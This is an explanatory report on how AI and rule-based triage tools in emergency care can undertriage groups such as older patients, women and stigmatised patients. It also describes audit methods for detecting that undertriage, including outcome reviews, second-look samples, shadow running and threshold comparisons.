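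Changing the tone of a note can affect a model's decisions far more than changing the patient's name, age, sex or race. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced phrases with ones expressing doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care for the altered notes, and a single sentence was enough to shift their decisions. More reasoning helped somewhat, and having the model first rewrite the note neutrally helped less.

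The study measured choices such as the dose of a painkiller, so it doesn't show how much triage levels would change. It does show that ordinary swap tests can miss bias that comes from the wording of notes. If nurses write phrases that express doubt more often about one group, software could rank that group lower without responding to race or sex, and swapping the race or sex label wouldn't detect this.

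### What the test cannot see

A system can ignore a patient's recorded sex and still miss a larger share of women than men. If it ranks heart attack patients as urgent only when they have chest pain, changing the sex in a record never changes the rank, so the system passes the test. But among the older heart attack patients described earlier, it would miss 22% of the women and 12% of the men.

Tests that change only a patient's description can miss undertriage that affects both versions of a patient alike. The test of ChatGPT Health found no significant effects of race or sex, although the tool undertriaged half of the emergencies. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1, but its choice differed between the two versions in only about 7% of those patients' pairs.

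When a rank changes, the test doesn't show which of the two ranks was right. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that a matched pair can show that the edit caused the difference, but not why the model responded to it. Lee and colleagues assume that the correct rank doesn't depend on sex or race, because the ESI has no separate rules by sex or race, but they accept that sex can sometimes be medically relevant.

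That assumption would be dangerous for age, because older patients in the Boston data were at higher risk than younger patients at the same triage level. A system may well be right to rank an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old with the same complaint and vital signs, and it may undertriage older patients if it never does so. Age swaps are also hard to make realistic, because the drugs and past illnesses in the record still fit the original age.

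Supporters of the test can reply that it answers a narrower question well. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so average differences in how ill men and women are cannot explain a flip. A hospital with few patients from a minority can still create thousands of test records, whereas measuring a miss rate requires enough seriously ill patients from that group. The test can also reveal faults that other checks do not detect. Men's and women's hospital admission rates were within 1.3 percentage points of each other at every level DeepSeek assigned, so it would have passed a check of calibration by sex despite its strong bias in chest pain.

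Testers can get a better idea of which patients the system misses by swapping symptoms instead of labels. They could take the triage notes of people with confirmed heart attacks and replace the chest pain with nausea and tiredness. The underlying danger stays the same by design, so if the system ranks the new note lower, it may miss patients with those symptoms. Clinicians would still have to judge whether the new note gives enough warning to justify an urgent rank.

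## What do tests against real patients' outcomes show?

What later happened to a patient can often show which of two ranks was right, which a swap test can't do. Researchers have the system rank patients whose outcomes are already known, using only the triage information, and then count how many of the patients who became critically ill were ranked low. Few studies have done this separately for each group of patients. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, only seven of the 57 triage studies reviewed in a journal viewpoint gave results by group.

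### Pairs of patients, only one of whom deteriorated

HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes an early large test. Williams and colleagues gave a language model 10,000 pairs of emergency visits, and in 89% of them it picked the more urgent patient, as judged by ESI level rather than by the patients' outcomes.

Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, instead judged language models by what later happened to patients. They used records from two American emergency departments, at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, to pair patients. The two patients in each pair had looked about equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to predict which patient was more likely to deteriorate and choose whom to see first. With neutral clinical information, all three performed well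 above chance, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a news release from the researchers' own institution, UT Southwestern Medical Center.

The researchers then added a single detail to the record of the patient who had deteriorated and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, or about 4,100 for each detail and model. Alexander reports these results:

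- Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from the patient who deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This label did harm in every model and at both hospitals.
- A history of psychiatric emergencies did the same in up to 9.5%.
- Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.
- Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

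The first two figures are maximums, so the usual effect was smaller. Suppose the system orders the queue by comparing every pair of patients, and 20 others look as ill as the patient in question. Losing 9.4% of the comparisons with those 20 would move the patient back about two places. The label would probably matter less in comparisons with patients who looked clearly more or less ill.

This design changes only one detail, so a consistent shift must come from that detail, and the patient's outcome shows that the shift was for the worse. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the wording result, because it would affect both wordings alike.

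However, the two wordings do not always state the same facts. One comparison paired "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is at greater immediate risk of an overdose or infection, so giving them a lower priority is hard to defend. Another paired "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". The neutral version mentions more illness, so a model could reasonably give that patient a higher priority.

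The test also does not measure how often the models miss real frequent visitors, because the researchers added the label to patients whose outcomes were already fixed. If people who really come 17 times a year deteriorate less often than others with the same vital signs, ranking them somewhat lower could be correct on average but still wrong for those who do deteriorate. To settle this, researchers would need to compare miss rates between actual frequent visitors and everyone else.

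The finding on race is reassuring about how these three models respond to a stated race, and it fits the swap tests in which several models did not rank disadvantaged patients lower. But like those tests, it does not show that the models identify critically ill Black and white patients at the same rate.

Jarrett advised testing each tool against real outcomes before use, because the bias varied between models. The experiment compared pairs of patients instead of ranking everyone in a waiting room, and no patient's care depended on it.

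### AI advice to nurses at Yale New Haven

A model that ranks patients well on old records may change little if nurses ignore it. The main evidence from live use comes from Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, where the TriageGO tool advised triage nurses. Taylor and colleagues reported on accuracy and waiting times in *NEJM AI*, and a second paper by largely the same team covered equity.

*AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a promotional announcement in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that time to initial care fell by 33%. It also reports that "time-to-care" for critically ill patients fell by 17.3%, with "median 58 minutes" in brackets. The 58 minutes could be the new median, in which case the old one was about 70 minutes. It could also be the time saved, but the old median would then have been over five and a half hours, which is more plausible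 as a wait for an intensive care bed than for a doctor.

The announcement also mentions the "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients, presumably to less urgent levels. The safety of this for older patients needs a separate check, because in the Boston data described earlier, people over 80 at level 3 were more than three times as likely as younger adults to have a critical outcome. If a tool moved the same share of both groups down without regard to risk, it would demote over three times as many critically ill patients per 1,000 older people as per 1,000 younger adults.

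Taylor and colleagues found that the results varied with how often nurses agreed with the system. The advice may help nurses who follow it. Alternatively, nurses who already triage well may tend to agree with good software, and would have had better results than other nurses even without it. Comparing each nurse's decisions before and after the rollout would help distinguish between these explanations.

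In *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) examined whether the benefits differed between groups. Detection of high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for white patients, according to AI CERTs, a weak source for these figures. The direction matches Becker's announcement.

If the figures are right, undertriage fell when the tool was used, and fell more for Black patients. The figures don't show whether a gap between Black and white patients remained. For example, if sensitivity had been 70% for Black patients and 80% for white patients, it would have risen to 77.7% and 82.4%, and Black patients would still have been missed more often. Judging the gain would also require knowing the false-alarm rate.

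Ashour and colleagues judged the equity study to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because it compared the periods before and after the rollout without control hospitals. Triage can improve a good deal for other reasons. In Ontario, the share of heart attack patients ranked too low fell by a third in about four years, long before AI triage software was in use.

A live system can also affect the outcomes researchers use to judge it. If staff send flagged patients to intensive care more readily, and intensive care counts as a critical outcome, the system will seem to have found more critical patients. Three of the seven authors, including the two who led the data analysis, were affiliated with the tool's maker, Beckman Coulter Diagnostics. An independent trial with a control group would be much stronger evidence, although these concerns don't mean the result is wrong.

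### Risk models compared with triage scales

Ashour and colleagues' review from October 2026 has the best summary of how risk models perform. It pooled four studies of adults, published between 2018 and 2021, and found an AUROC of 0.874. Each study also tested a conventional triage method on its own patients. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.860 to 0.894, and those of conventional triage from 0.740 to 0.797. Ashour and colleagues expect a model's AUROC at a new hospital to fall between 0.803 and 0.922.

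Part of the models' advantage comes from how the AUROC treats ties. A five-level scale gives many pairs of patients the same level, and each tie counts as half a correct answer. If 40% of pairs are tied and the scale orders 95% of the others correctly, its AUROC is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. A risk score has few ties, but it loses some of this advantage once the software converts it into five levels for the nurse.

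The reviewers also estimated that, under their assumptions, using the models at a working threshold might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Three or four extra false alarms for each additional patient found would be a good exchange if the estimate held up. But the reviewers rated only one of the 14 prediction-model studies they checked for bias as low risk.

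The review's equity figures are projections that multiply a change in sensitivity by an assumed number of critically ill patients. They rest largely on the Yale New Haven rollout. The base case assumes that 2.5% of visits are critical, or 250 in every 10,000. With the gains that AI CERTs reports, this method would give about 19 fewer missed patients per 10,000 visits by Black patients and 6 fewer per 10,000 visits by white patients. This calculation expresses the rollout's result as a number of missed patients but adds no new evidence for it.

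Results for children vary more between groups. The medical education site ReachMD reports an AUROC of 0.88 for medical complaints and 0.71 for mental health complaints. The AUROC was 0.09 to 0.14 lower in infants under six months, and performance was 12% to 18% worse when a fever was described in Spanish. These differences are reasons to check each group separately, although a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean a higher miss rate.

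Sensitivity can be reported by group in routine care. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* describes software that monitored patients on general medical wards for deterioration. Its sensitivity was broadly similar across the social and demographic groups measured, though it gave more false alarms among the oldest patients. Triage is harder for this kind of software because a triage nurse usually has only one set of readings, while ward staff measure the same patient repeatedly.

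### Tools that patients use themselves

The clearest age difference comes from a tablet app in Turkey that uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026) tested the app on 2,274 adults who walked into a university hospital's emergency department with stable vital signs. Each patient chose one of 11 complaints and answered yes-or-no questions based on the Manchester scale. An emergency doctor who had not seen the app's result then assigned a Manchester category, which served as the reference standard. The study therefore measures agreement with doctors, not what later happened to the patients.

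The app put 6.3% of patients in a less urgent category than the doctor did, and 11.5% of those aged 60 or over. Undertriage did not differ by sex. Of the 1,238 patients whom doctors considered urgent, the app ranked 75 (6.1%) as non-urgent.

The 11.5% is a share of all older patients, not just the urgent ones, so it would be higher if more of them were urgent. This probably does not explain the whole difference. Doctors considered 54% of all patients urgent, and 11.5% is 1.8 times the overall rate, so if the app missed urgent patients equally often at every age, almost every older patient would have had to be urgent. Some of the difference could arise because a larger share of older patients were in the second most urgent category, where the app could rank patients too low by one, two or three steps.

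The app's pain question may explain some of the undertriage. Patients with a painful complaint who reported no warning signs rated their pain from 0 to 10, and the app set their category from that rating alone. A score of 4 or less meant a non-urgent rank. The average recorded score was 2.4 among undertriaged patients and 4.6 among those the app ranked correctly. Since age can dull pain, an older patient with a serious illness could truthfully enter a low score. Önler and colleagues suggest adding safeguards that take age into account.

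The app had a low miss rate, but it ranked 84% of patients as urgent, compared with the doctors' 54%. In the earlier queue example, an urgent group of that size would lengthen a missed patient's wait from 143 minutes to about 400. Önler and colleagues did not let the app affect anyone's care, and they advise against using it without professional triage.

The study excluded people who could not use the tablet without help or did not speak Turkish. Its results also leave out 970 patients who chose "Other" instead of one of the app's 11 listed complaints, and who were slightly older on average. Most of those with a recorded diagnosis had problems the app did not cover, such as limb pain, so difficulty with the technology was probably not the main reason they chose "Other".

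Tools for primary care have even less evidence by group. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found four prospective studies with real patients, and all four tools followed fixed rules. The reported undertriage rates of 2% to 17.2% are hard to compare, because the studies divided by different numbers and used different definitions:

- In Finland, the tool gave 151 of 877 patients (17.2%) a less urgent level than the nurse did. The study still called 97.6% of its results safe, because it counted an answer as unsafe only if the nurse considered the case urgent and the tool did not. Its sensitivity was 62.6%.
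- In the Netherlands, an app undertriaged 14 of 126 users (11%). The published sensitivity and specificity imply that 88 of them needed to call a doctor, which makes the miss rate 16%.
- In Canada, the rate was 2% of 581 patients, almost half of whom were in emergency departments. The tool caught all ten emergencies, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as about 26%.
- In the United States, a COVID-19 tool failed to recommend emergency care to 2 of the 16 people who went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Anyone who stayed at home because the tool had reassured them would not count as a miss.

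Pooling three of the studies gave an undertriage rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 92%, which is too wide to be useful. None of the four studies assessed harm to patients. Three recorded age and sex, but none compared triage accuracy between groups.

### How AI compares with nurses for each group

The table lists the systems that researchers have tested on real patients' records or in live use. It includes Wong's language model in Hong Kong, described earlier. Empty cells mean that figures are missing.

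| System | Judged against | Urgent cases | Miss rate, all patients | Miss rate by age | Miss rate by sex | Miss rate by race or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues' three language models | Later deterioration | One in each pair | | | | |
| Nurses advised by TriageGO | High-severity illness | | | | | Fell by 7.7 points (Black) and 2.4 points (white) |
| Wong's language model | Course of illness and treatment | 130 | 4.6% (nurses: 10%) | | | |
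| Four pooled risk models | Critical care or deterioration | | | | | |
| Turkish self-triage app | Emergency doctor | 1,238 | 6.1% | | | |
| Finnish symptom checker | Nurse | | 37.4% | | | |
| Dutch app | Telephone nurse | 88 | 16% | | | |
| Canadian symptom checker | Doctor | 10 | 0% | | | |
| American COVID-19 tool | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 16 | 12.5% | | | |

The figures in the fourth column can't be used to rank the systems, because each row uses a different definition of an urgent case. For the same reason, the nurses' 34% miss rate in the Kaiser study can't be used as the comparison in rows that lack one. A fair comparison requires the software and the nurses to rank the same patients, as they did in Wong's study. The software did better in that study, but it included only 130 urgent patients, which is too few to divide into groups.

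Nurses at Yale New Haven seem to have detected more serious illness in both Black and white adults when they had AI advice, and the gain was larger for Black patients. The study compared a period with the advice to a period without it, and did not test the software alone.

Nobody knows whether AI prioritises **older people** better than nurses do. The Turkish app ranked them too low more often than it did other patients, but this was judged only against doctors' opinions rather than patients' outcomes. The app's results are also a poor guide to how risk models would perform, because those models can take age and medication into account.

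There is even less evidence about **women**. The Turkish study found no difference by sex, but all its patients had normal vital signs and it did not track their eventual diagnoses. The best evidence that nurses undertriage women concerns heart attacks, and none of these studies reports a miss rate for women with heart attacks.

Ashour and colleagues projected that AI advice would benefit **people who do not speak the local language**, but the results for fever descriptions in Spanish suggest it might leave them worse off. The two findings concern different tools and age groups, so both could be true.

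Labelling patients as **frequent visitors or as having a psychiatric history** can clearly mislead language models. UT Southwestern Medical Center notes a similar pattern in human triage, but Jarrett and colleagues compared models with patients' outcomes, not with nurses. Showing triage nurses the same pairs, with and without the label, would reveal whether it misleads nurses or models more.

The table has no column for **patients with atypical presentations** because none of these studies includes a figure for them. A hospital could produce one from its own records by taking everyone with a final diagnosis of a heart attack, splitting them by whether the triage note mentions chest pain, and comparing how many in each group the nurses and the software ranked low.

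## Which audits catch undertriage once a system is in use?

Most of the tests described so far used past records or invented patients. Once a system is in use, a hospital has to find the missed patients among the thousands ranked low, while staff are acting on the system's advice. Trauma centres and researchers who study missed diagnoses have long faced a similar problem, and they mostly use outcome audits, which check past decisions against what later happened to the patients. These audits find real errors, but they overlook patients who never got a diagnosis. Reassessing a random sample of low-ranked patients is the most direct way to estimate how many such patients there are.

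### The trauma-centre grid

When an injured patient is on the way, a trauma centre decides whether to call a full team of surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses. Later, registry staff work out the patient's Injury Severity Score. They grade the worst injury in each body region, normally from 1 to 5, then add the squares of the three highest grades. A single grade 4 injury scores 16, and a score of 16 or more counts as a major injury. The Cribari grid compares this score with the team's response. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for 2,076 admissions to a trauma centre in Ohio.

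| | Score of 16 or more | Lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 202 | 203 | 405 |
| Partial team | 145 | 495 | 640 |
| No team, only a later consultation | 218 | 813 | 1,031 |
| Total | 565 | 1,511 | 2,076 |

The Cribari undertriage rate is the share of patients without a full team who turned out to have a major injury. At this hospital it was 363 out of 1,671, or 21.7%. The Peng method divides the same 363 patients by all 565 with a major injury, which gives a miss rate of 64.2%. The American College of Surgeons considers undertriage below 5% acceptable, but that target means little unless the denominator is specified. If this hospital had sent full teams to enough of the missed patients to lower its Cribari rate to 5%, it would still have missed about 69 of the 565, or 12%.

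A centre can fill in the grid separately for each age group. Dunham and colleagues' published counts imply that 137 of the 208 patients aged 70 or over with a major injury (66%) got no team at all, compared with 81 of the 357 younger ones (23%).

That isn't strong evidence of systematic undertriage, because the score measures damage to the body rather than urgency. According to *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, registry staff assign the score weeks after the injury, and it wasn't designed to identify who needs emergency treatment. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, a Swedish study, 21% of the patients whom the grid counted as overtriaged needed an emergency intervention, compared with 11% of those it counted as undertriaged.

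Of the 218 patients in Ohio who had a major injury but no trauma team, 177 had fallen down stairs or from standing height. Their hospital mortality was 5.5%, compared with 16.7% for those who got a full or partial team. Dunham and colleagues doubt that a team would have helped many of the older patients. When they counted only patients with a major injury who also died or had a long stay, undertriage fell to 9.8% of the patients without a team. Another method, based on bleeding in the skull, consciousness and injury score, gave a rate of 11.0% and required reading only one chart in eight.

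An alternative to the injury score is to look at the treatment each patient needed. The Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) lists the Need for Trauma Intervention criteria. A hospital should review a patient for possible undertriage if no team came and any of these applied:

- a transfusion of red blood cells within four hours
- transfer from the emergency department to the operating theatre within 90 minutes
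- transfer from the emergency department to intensive care, and a stay there of at least three days
- mechanical ventilation within three days, except during anaesthesia for a procedure
- death within 60 hours.

*Clinical Implications of Over- and Under-Triage Using Need for Trauma Intervention* (2024) applied both the Cribari rule and the intervention rule to 1,030,526 patients in an American database. Sensitivity was 43% by the Cribari rule and 49% by the intervention rule, so undertriage was common by either standard. Older age and female sex were associated with undertriage under both rules. This agreement makes the associations more credible, though the intervention rule, like other standards based on intensive care, can miss frail patients.

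Koch, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Undertriage in geriatric trauma*, used a longer list of criteria that includes abnormal vital signs. At 12 German and Swiss centres, 288 patients aged 70 or over met at least one criterion, and 155 of them (54%) got no team. The study reports no comparable rate for younger patients, so the 54% can't show that older patients fared worse. Staff often failed to act on one warning sign, low blood pressure. Of 37 older patients who had it and needed a team, 21 got none.

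Age alone may be too broad a category for such an audit. In *Prehospital undertriage of older injured patients in western Switzerland*, the risk of undertriage was particularly high for older women who had fallen, injured their heads and remained fully or almost fully conscious.

### Looking back from a stroke or heart attack

For illnesses, the closest equivalent to the trauma grid is SPADE, short for symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error. Researchers start with patients admitted for a dangerous disease and look for earlier visits at which doctors may have missed it:

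1. List everyone admitted with the disease, for example a stroke.
2. Find those whom an emergency department had sent home with some other diagnosis in the previous 30 days.
3. Check which of those diagnoses occurred more often than among emergency patients in general.
4. Check the timing. Visits for a missed stroke should cluster in the last few days before admission, while coincidental visits should be spread evenly over the month.
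5. Look forward from the suspicious symptoms, and count how many patients sent home with them were later admitted with the disease.

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, used an early form of this method on 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states. In 12.7% of them, an emergency department had recently sent the patient home with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. That figure is an upper limit on missed strokes, because some of those visits were coincidental. At the earlier visits, dizziness was 2.4 times as common as expected and headache 1.9 times as common, and visits for both clustered just before the stroke. Back pain and stomach pain showed neither pattern. Newman-Toker and colleagues therefore counted the visits for headache or dizziness as probable misses, which preceded 1.2% of stroke admissions.

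After adjustment, the odds of a probable miss were 33% higher for women than for men. Compared with white patients, they were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30% higher for Hispanic patients. Age had the largest effect, in the opposite direction to its effect in the trauma studies. Doctors had probably missed 4.0% of strokes in patients aged 18 to 44, compared with 0.6% in those aged 75 and over.

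Doctors may well miss more strokes in young people because they don't expect them. But the method also undercounts missed strokes in older patients, because it includes only people who were sent home and leaves out those admitted with the wrong diagnosis. Women have more harmless headaches and dizziness than men, so more of their earlier visits may have been unrelated to their strokes, which would inflate the result for women.

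An audit limited to strokes and heart attacks can also miss the diseases that doctors overlook most often. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* covered ten conditions in Americans aged 65 or over and looked back nine days. It found a potential error before 4.5% of 302,837 emergency admissions. The rate was 3.4% for bleeding in the brain and 17% for an abscess in the spine.

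In *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, Sharp, Baecker and colleagues applied the full method to 44,473 heart attack admissions in one health system. They found 574 probable misses (1.3%), all in patients sent home with chest pain or breathlessness. In the forward-looking analysis, about one in 640 patients sent home with those symptoms was admitted with a heart attack within 30 days. The 1.3% excludes people whose heart attack had caused only nausea or weakness, who are the most important patients for a triage audit to find.

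SPADE detects missed diagnoses, but a patient can get an urgent rank, see a doctor within minutes and still go home with the wrong diagnosis. To audit triage, a hospital would have to look up the rank given at each earlier visit. If half of the women with a missed heart attack had a low rank, compared with a quarter of the men, triage would probably be part of the problem. If the shares were equal, the hospital should look more closely at what happened after triage.

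### Warning events

Hospitals also search their records for events that suggest an earlier mistake. Common examples are a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival, a return and admission within 72 hours, and a death soon after discharge. A computer can find these events within days, but a clinician has to read the chart to decide whether anyone made a mistake.

*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* shows how much reading this kind of audit takes. The researchers searched a year of records from five children's emergency departments for three warning events.

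| Warning event | Records flagged | Share with a missed opportunity to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Return within 10 days, then admission | 1,996 | 3.0% |
| Move to a higher level of care within 24 hours | 829 | 1.9% |
| Death within 24 hours | 112 | 0% |

Reviewers found 76 missed opportunities, one for every 39 records flagged. They dismissed 95% of the records after a quick look, so they may have overlooked some errors. A triage audit could give reviewers less to read by flagging only patients ranked low.

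*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* suggests having AI do the first screening, which would include discarding cases in which the earlier symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease. That would save time, but it could discard atypical presentations. If the filter doesn't link tiredness with heart attacks, it will remove the patients whom triage is most likely to miss.

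The length of the window involves a similar compromise. A 72-hour window counts fewer coincidences than a 30-day one, but it misses patients who come back later. Newman-Toker and colleagues note that about a quarter of the major strokes that occur within a month of a minor one come after the first week.

Patients who leave before a clinician sees them need a separate check. In the stroke study, the few patients who had left against medical advice had almost three times the odds of a probable miss. These patients had begun their care, so the figure may not apply to people who leave the waiting room unseen. A hospital can compare how often patients who seem urgent leave in each group and, the next day, phone a random sample of those who left.

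Clinicians can also learn from individual cases. Jeremiah Hinson of Johns Hopkins told Brooks that nurses should hear when a patient they put at level 4 soon needed intensive care (*Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*). At one West Virginia hospital, the director of the emergency department reviews several charts with the triage nurses every month. Reviewing a few hand-picked charts is good teaching, but it can't show the miss rate. Computer rules such as those of Sax and colleagues can measure it because they cover every visit. In their study, the undertriage rate varied threefold between hospitals, so those with the highest rates have reason to investigate.

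### Why outcomes alone mislead

All these audits need recorded outcomes, and whether a patient's outcome is recorded depends partly on their rank. A patient with a low rank may get no blood test and therefore no diagnosis. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the invented example below, the system has the same sensitivity for two groups of 100 urgent patients. Staff test every patient ranked urgent, but in one group they rarely test those with a low rank. Untested patients go home and never get a diagnosis.

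| | Group tested often | Group tested rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients with an urgent rank | 70 | 70 |
| Urgent patients with a low rank | 30 | 30 |
| Number of these with a diagnosis | 24 | 6 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 74% | 92% |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 70% |

The group that staff neglect most appears to be the best served. An audit that compared the two groups would lead the hospital to investigate the wrong one. Adding more records would not help, because the diagnoses would still be missing. A hospital can correct the figures by offering the test to a random sample of low-ranked patients, regardless of how the nurse or the system assessed them.

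Good care can make undertriage look more common than it is. Suppose a system correctly ranks 70 of 100 urgent patients as urgent, but an audit counts patients as urgent only if they collapse. If prompt treatment prevents collapse in 28 of the 70, the audit finds 42 urgent patients ranked correctly and 30 missed, a sensitivity of 58% instead of 70%. The audit would identify most of the 28 as urgent if it also considered the final diagnosis and the treatment given.

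SPADE starts from hospital admissions, so it misses patients whom an emergency department sends home and who die without being admitted. According to *Acute myocardial infarction hospital admissions and deaths in England*, 51% of people who died of a heart attack had not been in hospital in the previous 28 days, though many of them probably never sought help. Even among those who had been in hospital, a third had no heart attack diagnosis in their hospital record. Linking emergency visits to the national death register would find both kinds of case, provided the death certificate is right.

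Nurses also correct some of the system's mistakes, so the department's miss rate can be lower than the system's own. Both rates matter because the department's rate stays lower only if nurses keep noticing those mistakes. To calculate both, the hospital has to store the system's recommendation and the final rank separately.

The software may limit how far nurses can correct undertriage. Brooks reports that at most hospitals using the Johns Hopkins tool, a nurse can move a patient only one level from the recommendation. A patient who should be at level 2 but gets a recommendation of level 4 could then reach only level 3. An audit should check how often nurses moved patients up by the one level allowed, since some of those patients may have needed a larger change.

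### A second look at patients ranked low

A second-look sample doesn't require waiting for an outcome. Someone who doesn't know the system's ranking reassesses a random sample of the patients it ranked low. Suppose a hospital's system ranked 6,000 patients aged 65 or over low in a year. Experienced nurses reassess 400 of them, about eight a week, and find that 12 were urgent.

The estimated number of missed patients is

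6,000 × 12/400 = 180.

The sample could easily have included a few more or fewer urgent patients by chance. The 95% interval for the rate is 1.7% to 5.2%, or between 103 and 310 missed patients, using Wilson's formula, which suits small proportions.

The sample says nothing about older patients with an urgent rank, so the hospital also needs to know how many of those were truly urgent by the same standard. If there were 420, the estimated sensitivity is

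420/(420 + 180) = 70%,

with an interval from 58% (420/730) to 80% (420/523). The hospital now knows that the system probably misses at least a fifth of its urgent older patients. It does not yet know whether this is worse than for younger patients, which would take a second sample.

Reassessing nurses may expect to find nothing if they know that everyone in the sample had a low rank, so the sample should include some patients with an urgent rank. The second assessment should follow within minutes, because a patient who gets worse during a two-hour wait may have had the right rank at the start. When nurses find an urgent patient who was ranked too low, they must move that patient up at once, so the audit also prevents some harm.

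A hospital may want to look harder at the patients it worries about most, but it must then weight the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 had non-specific complaints, and nurses reassess 200 of these and 200 of the other 5,000. They find ten urgent patients in the first sample and two in the second. The estimate is

1,000 × 10/200 + 5,000 × 2/200 = 50 + 50 = 100.

Ignoring the weights would give 180 again, because the sample contained far more patients with non-specific complaints than the queue did.

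A second assessment, like an expert panel, can miss illnesses that seem harmless to everyone. Adding a blood test and a heart tracing to the conversation with the patient would catch some of these cases. To find the rest, the hospital still needs to know what happened to patients later.

### Running a system in the background

In shadow running, a system ranks live patients and stores the ranks without showing them to staff, while nurses triage as usual. This is safer than a launch, and it gives each patient two ranks, one from the nurse and one from the system. The table shows a hypothetical result for 200 urgent older patients.

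| | System ranks urgent | System ranks low |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse ranks urgent | 130 | 30 |
| Nurse ranks low | 25 | 15 |

The nurses missed 40 patients (20%) and the system missed 45 (22.5%), but they missed mostly different people. If the hospital let the system decide alone, 25 patients would gain an urgent rank and 30 would lose one. Before the launch, clinicians should read the charts of those 30 patients to see what they had in common. If most had non-specific complaints, the hospital would know that nurses should question the system's low ranks for patients with such complaints.

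Shadow running still has the selective labels problem, because the nurse's ranking determined who got tested. Some urgent patients whom only the system would have caught may have gone home undiagnosed, so the true figure could be higher than 25. The comparison therefore tends to favour the nurses. A second-look sample of patients whom the system ranked urgent and the nurse ranked low would correct this.

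Shadow running also can't show how nurses will respond to the advice. They may come to rely on it and stop noticing patients they would once have moved up. To detect this after the launch, a hospital could have nurses enter their own triage level before they see the recommendation, at least for a random share of patients. If the nurses' own levels become less accurate over time, the system is weakening the judgement that is meant to catch its errors.

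The method is useful again at every update. The hospital can run the new version in the background for a few weeks, while the old one stays in use, and list the patients whose rank would change. Before any outcomes are known, the list could show that the update would lower the rank of, say, 8% of older patients but only 2% of younger ones.

### Just above and just below the threshold

None of these audits measures how much harm a low rank does. Auditors can estimate this by comparing patients just below the threshold for urgency with those just above it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a system treats patients as urgent from a risk score of 20%, those who score 19% and those who score 21% are almost equally ill and differ mainly in how long they wait. A sudden change in their outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the wait. Comparing all patients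 ranked low with all those ranked urgent would not isolate this effect, because the urgent patients were sicker to begin with.

Suppose 5% of older patients just below the threshold die within 30 days, compared with 4% just above it. The difference of one percentage point understates the effect of priority, because nurses override some ranks. If 90% of the patients just above the threshold are in fact seen quickly, and so are 30% of those just below, the effect of being seen quickly is

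(5% − 4%)/(90% − 30%) = 1.7 percentage points.

Analysts also have to account for the slight rise in risk with the score, usually by fitting a line on each side of the threshold. If the effect were 1.7 points for older patients and close to zero for younger ones, the hospital would have a good reason to lower the threshold for older patients. At centres that use a numerical cut-off to decide when to call the trauma team, this kind of comparison could also help settle the dispute about older trauma patients.

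The design fails if staff can push a score past the threshold, for example by recording a slightly faster pulse for a patient who worries them. One sign of this is unusually many patients just above the threshold and too few just below it. The design also needs many patients. With 1,000 on each side, chance alone could easily produce a gap of one percentage point. The design can't be used with a language model that gives no risk score.

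The main drawback of threshold comparisons is that their results apply only to patients near the threshold. Someone having a heart attack with normal vital signs may get a score of 2%, far below it. A hospital can use threshold comparisons to check whether the threshold is in the right place, but a second-look sample is more likely to find that patient.

### Who has to look

Trauma centres must audit undertriage to keep their status. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires them to review their undertriage and overtriage rates, unexpected transfers to intensive care and every death. For each death, a committee must record whether there was an opportunity for improvement. Centres must also complete 80% of their registry records within 60 days of discharge, so the figures are seldom more than a few months old. The required reviews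 don't include a comparison by age, sex or race.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their makers will have to monitor performance after sale, and hospitals will have to supervise the systems in use and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to look back 30 days from a patient's stroke, but probably too short to collect enough urgent patients from a small group of patients. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

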